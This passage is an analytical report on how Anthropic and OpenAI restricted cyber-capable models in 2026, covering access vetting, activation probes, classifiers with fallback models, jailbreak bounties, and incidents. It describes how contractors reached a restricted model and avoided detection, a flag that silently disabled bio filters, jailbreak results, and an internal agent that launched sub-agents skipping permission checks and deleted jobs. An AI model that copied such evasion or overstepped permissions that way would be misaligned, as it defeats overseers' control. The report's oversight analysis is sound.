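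Some of the results came from favourable conditions. In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and left out the sandbox that normally confines an attacker who takes over part of the browser. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, although Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws.

Outside testers also found limits. According to Anthropic, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. In April, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and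 limits*. By 22 May, however, the institute had seen the model complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

No formal rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, had not led to the decision. The argument for waiting was that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found, and a general release would have let attackers find the rest.

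#### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 other organisations as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use the model through Anthropic or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

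On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

#### Which safeguards it ran with

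The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic's ordinary usage policy still applied. Probes monitored the model's internal activity for three kinds of request: prohibited use, such as writing a computer worm, which Anthropic expected to have almost no legitimate purpose; high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits; and ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

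Anthropic did not use the probes to block requests, so that its partners could work without interruption. It relied instead on monitoring and on selecting partners carefully. If someone with a partner's login asked for a worm, the probes could flag the request but would not stop the answer. Only the model's own training might lead it to refuse. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and many or most high-risk ones.

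#### What the partners found

In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Such totals need careful reading, because a flaw reported by a model is only a candidate until someone confirms it. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) distinguish between candidate reports, confirmed vulnerabilities and working attack chains, because each takes different work to produce and has a different value.

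Firefox provides firmer evidence than the overall total. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them as high severity. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model was much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

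Repair was slower than discovery. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 had been patched. Many of the reports were still recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Withholding the model gave defenders extra time, but they spent part of it waiting for overworked volunteers.

### A variant for many or a model for a few

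Axios contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of people with Anthropic's release to about 40 organisations. The difference is real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI's figure covered its whole programme, and most members would use the ordinary model with fewer interruptions. GPT-5.4-Cyber went to a more select group, whose size OpenAI did not give in its announcement. Each of Anthropic's partners could have many employees using Mythos Preview.

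The companies also loosened their models in different ways. OpenAI changed the weights through training, which produced a separate variant that it could offer, monitor and withdraw without changing the public model. Its concern was who could use that variant. Anthropic changed the settings around a general model that had no public version, so it had to worry about who could use the model at all.

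Under Anthropic's method, the company itself chose which defenders could use the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reports that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab objected to relying on a few private companies that do not answer to the public. Some open-source developers wanted a full release so that every defender could use the model. OpenAI similarly said that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and promised clear and objective criteria.

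OpenAI still uses judgement when admitting applicants to its programme. According to its help page for applicants, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approval depends partly on how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. A paid contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Over the summer, defenders left out of such programmes complained publicly.

Some critics doubted that withholding Mythos Preview achieved much. The security company AISLE found that small, freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE's researchers had shown those models the code that contained the flaws, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole programs and tested what it found, which is most of the work. An attacker could try to build a similar system by feeding a small model one piece of code at a time, but would need more skill and better tools. The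 restriction probably delayed less skilled attackers more than expert ones.

#### Does a permissive model need a stricter release?

OpenAI said in its April announcement that it considered its safeguards good enough for the broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for stronger models coming soon. It said that models trained to be more permissive for security work "require more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls."

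That position is easy to defend for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The model was about as capable as the public GPT-5.5, so the main reason to guard it more closely was that it refused fewer requests, and a developer that removes refusals has to control who uses the model instead.

A model's willingness to comply does not alone reliably separate guarded models from permissive ones, because a jailbreak can make a guarded model behave like a permissive one. OpenAI paid testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, against the monitor it built for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 1,375 hours, they found six that worked on every test request and 14 that worked on most. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable, partly because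 it could still detect and ban people who used a jailbreak.

Anthropic instead based its restrictions on capability. It had not trained Mythos Preview for security work, but it restricted the model more tightly than OpenAI restricted its variants. On 22 May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A week after repeating this on 2 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the release came less than three months after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview.

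A model's risk depends on both its capability and its refusals, so a weak model that agrees to everything does little damage, and a strong one can be safe enough to sell if it has good refusals. OpenAI's rule is sound when two models are equally capable, but it cannot show that the more guarded one is ready for public release.

### What an identity check can establish

OpenAI verifies individuals using a photo of a government-issued identity document, which the company Persona processes. In its general account checks, OpenAI may reject a document that has expired, shows signs of alteration, or has a portrait that does not match the applicant's selfie. Organisations describe their security work and name the workspace they will use, and OpenAI reviews the application before granting access.

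These checks can establish that an account belongs to a real person or organisation. That gives OpenAI someone to contact, ban or sue, and makes it harder for a banned user to return. But the remaining risks OpenAI lists include mistakes by its verification supplier and banned users returning under new identities.

**Intent** can't be checked with an identity document. An identity check on Peter Williams, the manager who sold his employer's exploits, would only have confirmed who he was. OpenAI asks applicants what they plan to do and monitors their later requests, but an honest tester and a dishonest one may make the same requests.

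OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check establishes only who the user is. Customers could prove that they control a website by placing a code on it, as website owners already do for other services. Permission to test someone else's system is harder to check automatically, because it is usually given in a contract between two other companies.

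The check does not stop an intruder who steals an approved user's account, because the approval comes with the account. Phishing-resistant logins help against fake login pages, which explains OpenAI's June requirement. They do not help if the attacker controls an employee's computer after login, and they do not protect an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person logging in each time. OpenAI allows customers to build trusted access into automated tools for testing and releasing software, which commonly use these keys. Anyone who copies a key can send requests as the customer until someone notices and cancels it.

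OpenAI sees least on **the customer's side** and relies most on contracts there. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of its application form, includes the participant terms in English. Under these terms, OpenAI approves particular keys and user accounts, which the customer may give only to staff who need them. The customer is responsible for everything done with these credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately. If misuse harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

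Customers must also keep security work in a separate workspace, and may not resell access or build it into products for outsiders. This makes misuse easier to trace, since requests from the public should never appear in that workspace. The contract gives customers a strong financial reason to control their staff, but they could still miss a theft, and the contract does not let OpenAI see what happens to an exploit after an employee copies it into an email.

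OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its current English application form, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it relies on its other safeguards to reduce the harm. Anthropic had fewer such safeguards for Mythos Preview because its classifiers did not block anything. In April, people Anthropic had not approved gained access to the model.

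## April 2026: contractors reach a restricted model

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, a few outsiders started using it. They were still using it two weeks later, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the access public.

In August Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used the model without permission in the spring, probably in the same incident. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had earlier failed for eleven months in the systems it provides to outside workers.

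### The Discord group

The users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members look for information about unreleased AI models. The members use bots to search unsecured websites for details that Anthropic and other developers have left there, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which Bloomberg did not name for security reasons. That work gave the contractor permission to use some Anthropic models and the software for evaluating them. The group then guessed where Mythos Preview was online from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models.

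Details of that format had leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps several leading developers train their models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the thieves got in through a third-party open-source tool and took about four terabytes of data. Bloomberg named Mercor only as the source of the information, so the contractor may have worked for a different company.

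If this account is right, Anthropic's systems accepted the contractor's existing access once the group knew the model's location. The location was hard to guess, but that could protect the model only until someone worked it out. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticised Anthropic for restricting access through vendor environments, the systems it sets up for outside contractors, instead of technical controls.

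Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not to cause damage. The users built simple websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

The source showed screenshots and a live demonstration of the model to Bloomberg, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). That is good evidence that the group had access, but it can't establish what else they did with the model. Bloomberg's wording suggests that the source was the contractor, who had an obvious reason to make the use sound harmless.

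Building websites was a sensible way for unapproved users to stay hidden, because Anthropic's probes checked for signs of hacking and a request for a web page contained none.

Anthropic told Reuters (2026) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Even if the access went no further, the group could still use Mythos Preview, because they could reach the model from the vendor environment.

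### The contractors' API key

Anthropic gave more detail on 14 August in its second Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the report's account of the contractors. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers write and grade examples for training AI, had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work.

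The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading by the security blog rud.is. Their route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it led to Mythos Preview, which was running without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

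This sounds very much like Bloomberg's story, but there are differences.

| | Bloomberg's account | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| People | A handful of Discord users, including one contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Method | The contractor's existing access and a guess at the model's location | An API key obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform |
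| Place | A vendor environment | A vendor environment |
| Models | Mythos Preview and other unreleased models | Mythos Preview and other models |
| Duration | From 7 April to about 21 April | About two weeks for Mythos Preview, several weeks for the route as a whole |
| How it came to light | A source spoke to Bloomberg | Somebody outside Anthropic sent a tip |

None of the sources says that these are the same incident. The Next Web covered both without connecting them. Neither rud.is nor *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary on the document, connected them.

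The two accounts probably describe the same incident, because the model, the month, the duration and the kind of system all match. The differences may come from how much each side knew or wanted to publish. For example, Bloomberg described one contractor and Anthropic described several, but Tom's Hardware wrote that the contractor had shared the model with colleagues. Separate incidents would be worse, because they would mean that two groups reached Anthropic's most restricted model through its vendors in the same month.

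#### What the contractors could have taken

Anthropic said that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks. It checked its logs and judged the risk to be low, according to thezvi. The users had gained only access to the model, so Anthropic could cut them off.

Anthropic took 90 minutes to react once somebody had told it, but its own monitoring had not stopped the contractors in the two weeks before that. Anthropic does sometimes catch stolen keys itself. According to rud.is, the Risk Report describes attackers who used a customer's account or key against that customer, and Anthropic caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. A few people building websites would be much harder to spot this way.

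thezvi thought it unlikely that the contractors had used Mythos Preview for biological weapons and worried far more about distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in dangerous skills. Over two weeks, that would take about 700 transcripts a day. A handful of people would struggle to produce so many by hand, but a program with an API key could do it easily. There is no evidence that the contractors tried.

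In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Mythos-class models or Claude Fable. It was a case of illicit distillation, which could have come from anywhere. The report covers only operations that Anthropic noticed, so it can't rule out misuse by people who were careful to look ordinary.

### Eleven months without biological filters

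The second failure affected far more people. AI developers pay large numbers of workers to talk to their models and judge the answers, and they use the results in training. Anthropic hires many of these workers through outside vendors, which give them access to its models on what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms.

Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers with the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. From then until April 2026, they did not block anything on the human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people used the platforms in that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

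The cause was a flag, a label attached to a request that determines how the system handles it. This flag let requests skip the blocking, and Anthropic had intended it only for internal use. Requests from the human feedback platforms also carried the flag, although the people sending them were mostly outside workers. Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure, which may be why a setting meant for staff applied to everyone.

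The flag also switched off the record of what the classifiers had found. This makes some sense when staff are testing a model with dangerous questions, because it keeps the results out of the queue that reviewers check for real misuse. But on the feedback platforms, it meant a worker could ask for help with a weapon and no warning would reach a reviewer. The log would be empty whether a filter had found nothing or was switched off, so the lack of warnings gave nobody a reason to look.

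Anthropic's plan for the ASL-3 safeguards listed several layers of protection, including real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. With several layers, one can catch what another misses. On the feedback platforms, a single setting removed the blocking and prevented its warnings from being reviewed.

The only remaining safeguard was the vendors' screening of the people they hired, which was weak. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its category for existing, rather than new, chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a job in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, would have been enough to gain access.

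### What the review found

Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, so it could search them after discovering the gap. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the human users had written for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff in the reported review |
|---|---|---|
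| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Other deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a few conversations were potentially dual use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger.

An exchange is usually one message and its answer, while a transcript can contain many exchanges, so dividing the 1,197 transcripts by the 133 million exchanges would not give a rate of misuse. The exchanges average about 2,700 per person, which gives an idea of how much access people had, although some workers must have done far more than others.

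The review is reasonably convincing about ordinary workers, because staff read every flagged transcript that had no innocent explanation. It is less convincing about someone who had joined as a red-teamer to get access, a possibility Anthropic had raised. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that group. If 34 of the 378 had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

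Anthropic also relied on the conversations being mostly short. According to rud.is, it reasoned that an amateur would need sustained help over weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon. thezvi disagreed, because someone stuck on one step might need only a single good answer.

A person can also get sustained help through many short conversations, which flagging transcripts one by one could miss. Anthropic's 30-day records are meant to address this problem. The review therefore makes large-scale, open misuse unlikely, but it could have missed a patient attacker.

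### The corrected rating for February

Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". In August it changed that rating to "low" because the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Anthropic's February report had a section on universal jailbreaks. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of people could use models with no biological classifiers. thezvi concluded that someone who claims to have defeated Anthropic's classifiers may simply have avoided them.

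The correction got less attention than another change in the August report. Anthropic also raised its current rating for the risk of models causing serious harm on their own initiative, again from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) led with that. This rating rose after incidents in cybersecurity tests, while the February rating for weapons rose because of the missing filters.

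Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction, since outsiders would have found it very hard to spot the gap. According to The Next Web, it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for similar ones, and no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. But all the figures come from Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

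Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report describes an example from inside the company, where an employee assigned an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended job on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by automatic monitoring.

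Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Why a cyber build could fail in the same way

The filters that failed on the feedback platforms covered biology, not hacking, so switching them off did not change how a model answered a request for an exploit. The gap is not evidence that a cyber safeguard failed or that anyone on the platforms used a model to attack a computer.

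It isn't evidence that nobody did, either. Sonnet 5 searched the transcripts for biological content, so a conversation about breaking into a bank would not have matched its instructions. rud.is points out that the Risk Report has no chapter on cyberattacks, which thezvi found odd. For most of the eleven months, though, Anthropic's public models were poor at writing exploits.

How the filters failed is more relevant to cyber models than the subject they covered. If only a setting separates a reduced-safeguard build from the public model, applying it to the wrong traffic gives the wrong users the less guarded version, and the developer may see no sign of it. Anthropic takes such risks seriously, yet its mistake lasted eleven months. A similar mistake with cyber classifiers is therefore quite plausible, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often it would happen.

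Anthropic's reasons for thinking that little harm was done would also be weaker for a cyber model. A biological weapon requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill, which take time to acquire and give the authorities some chance to intervene. An exploit needs no materials or laboratory, and Mythos Preview could write one overnight. The contractors had access to the restricted model for about two weeks, which would be long enough to write exploits with a similar cyber model.

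## June to September 2026: one model sold with and without cyber safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began selling one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 was restricted to partners in Project Glasswing, who could switch to it from Mythos Preview. The two have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them.

Both versions cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 did about as well in its cyber tests as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April, and Mythos 5 did slightly better in Anthropic's own tests. Because the new model was no weaker, the case for selling it to the public rested on the safeguards.

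### From probe to fallback

Fable 5's cyber safeguard has two stages, a probe and a classifier. The probe reads the model's activations, long lists of numbers that represent what a text is about and that the model computes as it processes the text. Because the model already computes them, the probe needs little extra computation, and Anthropic runs it on all of Fable 5's traffic.

The classifier, itself a language model, costs more to run, so it checks only what the probe passes on. In June the probe passed on anything suspicious. The September version widened this to anything related to cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's system card.

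To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most. It then repeatedly added new attacks written by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because they make large-scale abuse possible.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block.

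| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, worms, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
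| Benign use | Secure programming, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding from antivirus software, when they test a company's defences. Anthropic prohibits these techniques because they help attackers much more. The rule for finding flaws is harder to apply because it depends on what other widely available models can do. A classifier can't easily tell how hard a flaw is to find before somebody has found it, and what other models can find changes whenever a competitor releases a better one.

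The response to a blocked request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's website and apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The API, which other companies' software uses to send requests, returns a refusal and a reason by default. Developers can arrange for another model to take over, but if they don't, a block can halt an automated job.

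Similar classifiers cover biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of leading AI models.

### What the fallback model can't do

Falling back to Opus 4.8 is safe only if Opus 4.8 is much less useful to an attacker. ExploitBench tests this for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch, and has to build an exploit that works with the engine's usual protections on. Automatic checks record which of 16 markers the model reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

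The table compares the fallback model with the restricted versions from June and September, all without safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average markers reached, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Open-source programs: targets the model could crash | 61.5% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
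| Open-source programs: targets where it hijacked the program | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% | Not tested |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, but it rarely turns one into a working exploit. In the Firefox test, it often got only partway to controlling the program. Fallback therefore removes much more of the model's skill at attacking than at finding flaws, as Anthropic intended.

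That advantage lasts only if the fallback model stays weak while other models improve. In June Anthropic planned to send flagged requests to its most recent Opus model. By September it had a newer one, Opus 5, but still sent cyber requests to Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 had produced working exploits in 52.4% of the Firefox attempts. Honest users therefore lose more from a mistaken block each time the main model improves.

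### What 407 flags in 410 attempts mean

When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns, and in half of them the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

Three misses in 410 is a rate of 0.7%. If each attempt independently had that chance of going unflagged, someone who made 95 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one going unflagged. An unflagged attempt may still fail to produce an exploit, and dozens of flags on one account would give Anthropic good reason to investigate it.

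However, nobody in these runs was trying to evade the safeguards, so the 99.3% detection rate measures how well the classifiers recognise undisguised exploit writing. It is close to a best case, and weak evidence of how they would perform against a skilled attacker.

The delay matters because the customer uses the full model until a request is flagged. Twenty-seven turns is 9% of the limit, and on a task like this the model probably spends many of them reading code and reproducing the crash, as a programmer fixing the flaw would. Anthropic also ran cyber tests with Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests without falling back, and reported that the model made no progress. The turns before a flag therefore seem to have provided little help with exploits in June. A future model that can write an exploit in 20 turns would need a classifier that flags it sooner.

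### Attempts to break the safeguards

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It wanted jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

The UK AI Security Institute made progress sooner. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably make it complete a long one. The institute was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned against using the time it had needed to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short time.

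Another outside tester put single harmful questions to Fable 5 and found that it complied with none, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because the classifiers handled known jailbreaks well, but experts could devise a new one that worked for short answers.

Anthropic's most prominent result came from a bug bounty, a competition that rewarded participants for breaking the safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that effort went into the public part of the competition, which used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5. The public part drew about 100,000 attempts, or one every 36 seconds of the estimated working time, so few can have been elaborate. Two succeeded, both on simpler tasks.

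A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants in both competitions could neither automate their attacks through the API nor return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker might be able to do both.

Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and gave it up to 400 turns to make another model complete short offensive tasks. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually do, so failures reflected the safeguards and not a lack of skill. But it had also used automated attackers to train the classifiers, which may have made them better at stopping automated attackers than at stopping human ones.

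Outside opinion at the launch was divided. In Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger predicted that even the laziest adversary would get past the safeguards. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested Fable 5 on authorised, multi-step exploitation work and found that it passed every turn to Opus 4.8. O'Reilly's test and the bounty are good evidence against Guillemet's prediction, but the institute's results leave more doubt about whether the safeguards would stop patient, expert attackers.

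By September the safeguards had held up about as well on the new version, Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack them, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic reported no sign of a "critical" jailbreak, its term for one that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and adds greatly to an attacker's abilities.

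### How much honest work the safeguards block

O'Reilly had permission for his work, but Fable 5 refused to do any of it. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small mistake or a minor jailbreak lets through only harmless work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

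Early on, an average of fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. That figure covers all users, including those who never ask about security, so the rate must have been far higher for security engineers.

While a US government order kept both models off the market in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a bypass that researchers at Amazon had reported. The classifier blocked the bypass in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

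thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the trade. A customer annoyed at getting Opus 4.8 in 5% of sessions should not compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which was never on offer to the public. Without the strict safeguards, that customer would have had Opus 4.8 all the time. This is right for most people, but not for a defender who qualifies for Mythos 5 and is waiting for approval. Unreliable access also has its own cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

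#### The price on ordinary tasks

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, again have identical weights. Anthropic loosened the safeguards on the public version so that anyone could use it to look for flaws in source code, but continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code while defenders usually have it. Axios reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and that there would be 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

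Comparing the two versions on work unrelated to hacking directly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance on that work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. TechSpot reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a difference equivalent to three or four tasks.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) considers the gap real because each model's score has a standard error, a measure of random variation, of about two points. But the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a gap of 5.1 could still be due to chance. Anthropic provides better evidence in a footnote quoted by paddo, where it attributes the gap to tasks in which the cyber safeguards intervened. It adds that the test used earlier, less precise safeguards, so the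 version that customers received may have lost fewer points.

On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a score of zero whenever its safeguards were triggered. That score understates what someone using the app would get, because Opus 4.8 would answer instead, but it is realistic for a program with no fallback.

Fallback can also make an honest user less safe. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. According to paddo, Anthropic's September system card describes a test in which the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack was on an answer from the fallback model, and none succeeded on the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. When traffic looked dangerous, the classifiers had passed it to a model with weaker defences.

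paddo also quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Fallback is thus a good way to limit what an attacker can do with the model's strongest skills, but not to make every answer safer.

#### Version 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, but blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8.

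If the cyber figures from September and November are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as much cyber work as Fable 5 did at its launch. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They also seem to reduce performance on ordinary work only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific tasks.

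The restricted version's lead over Anthropic's other models is less clear. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. But the two were roughly equal at finding flaws on Anthropic's other tests, according to a company footnote cited by Mediasat. Keeping Mythos 5.2 from the public limits access to this skill less if other models have it too, so the safeguards on Opus 5.5 now matter more.

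### Lifting safeguards one subject at a time

The name "Mythos 5" covers versions with different permissions. Glasswing partners got the model without the cyber safeguards, while the version planned for biology researchers kept them. Biologists don't need a model that writes exploits, and someone who steals a biologist's login should not have access to one.

The first new users of Mythos 5.1 came through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which paddo says was open only to US organisations. The Cyber Verification Program did not yet include the model in September, so Anthropic told security teams to apply for Opus 5 with fewer restrictions instead. By November both programmes offered Mythos 5.2.

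Anthropic also uses the restricted model in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. All customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without verification. They get the model's findings but can't give it instructions. This resembles the strictest form of differential access proposed in 2025, in which the operator keeps the model and sells its work as a service. Claude Security can reach many more defenders than a vetting programme can, and a stolen login exposes less than direct access to the model would. A customer who needs an exploit to test a patch still has to apply for Mythos.

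### Thirty days of records

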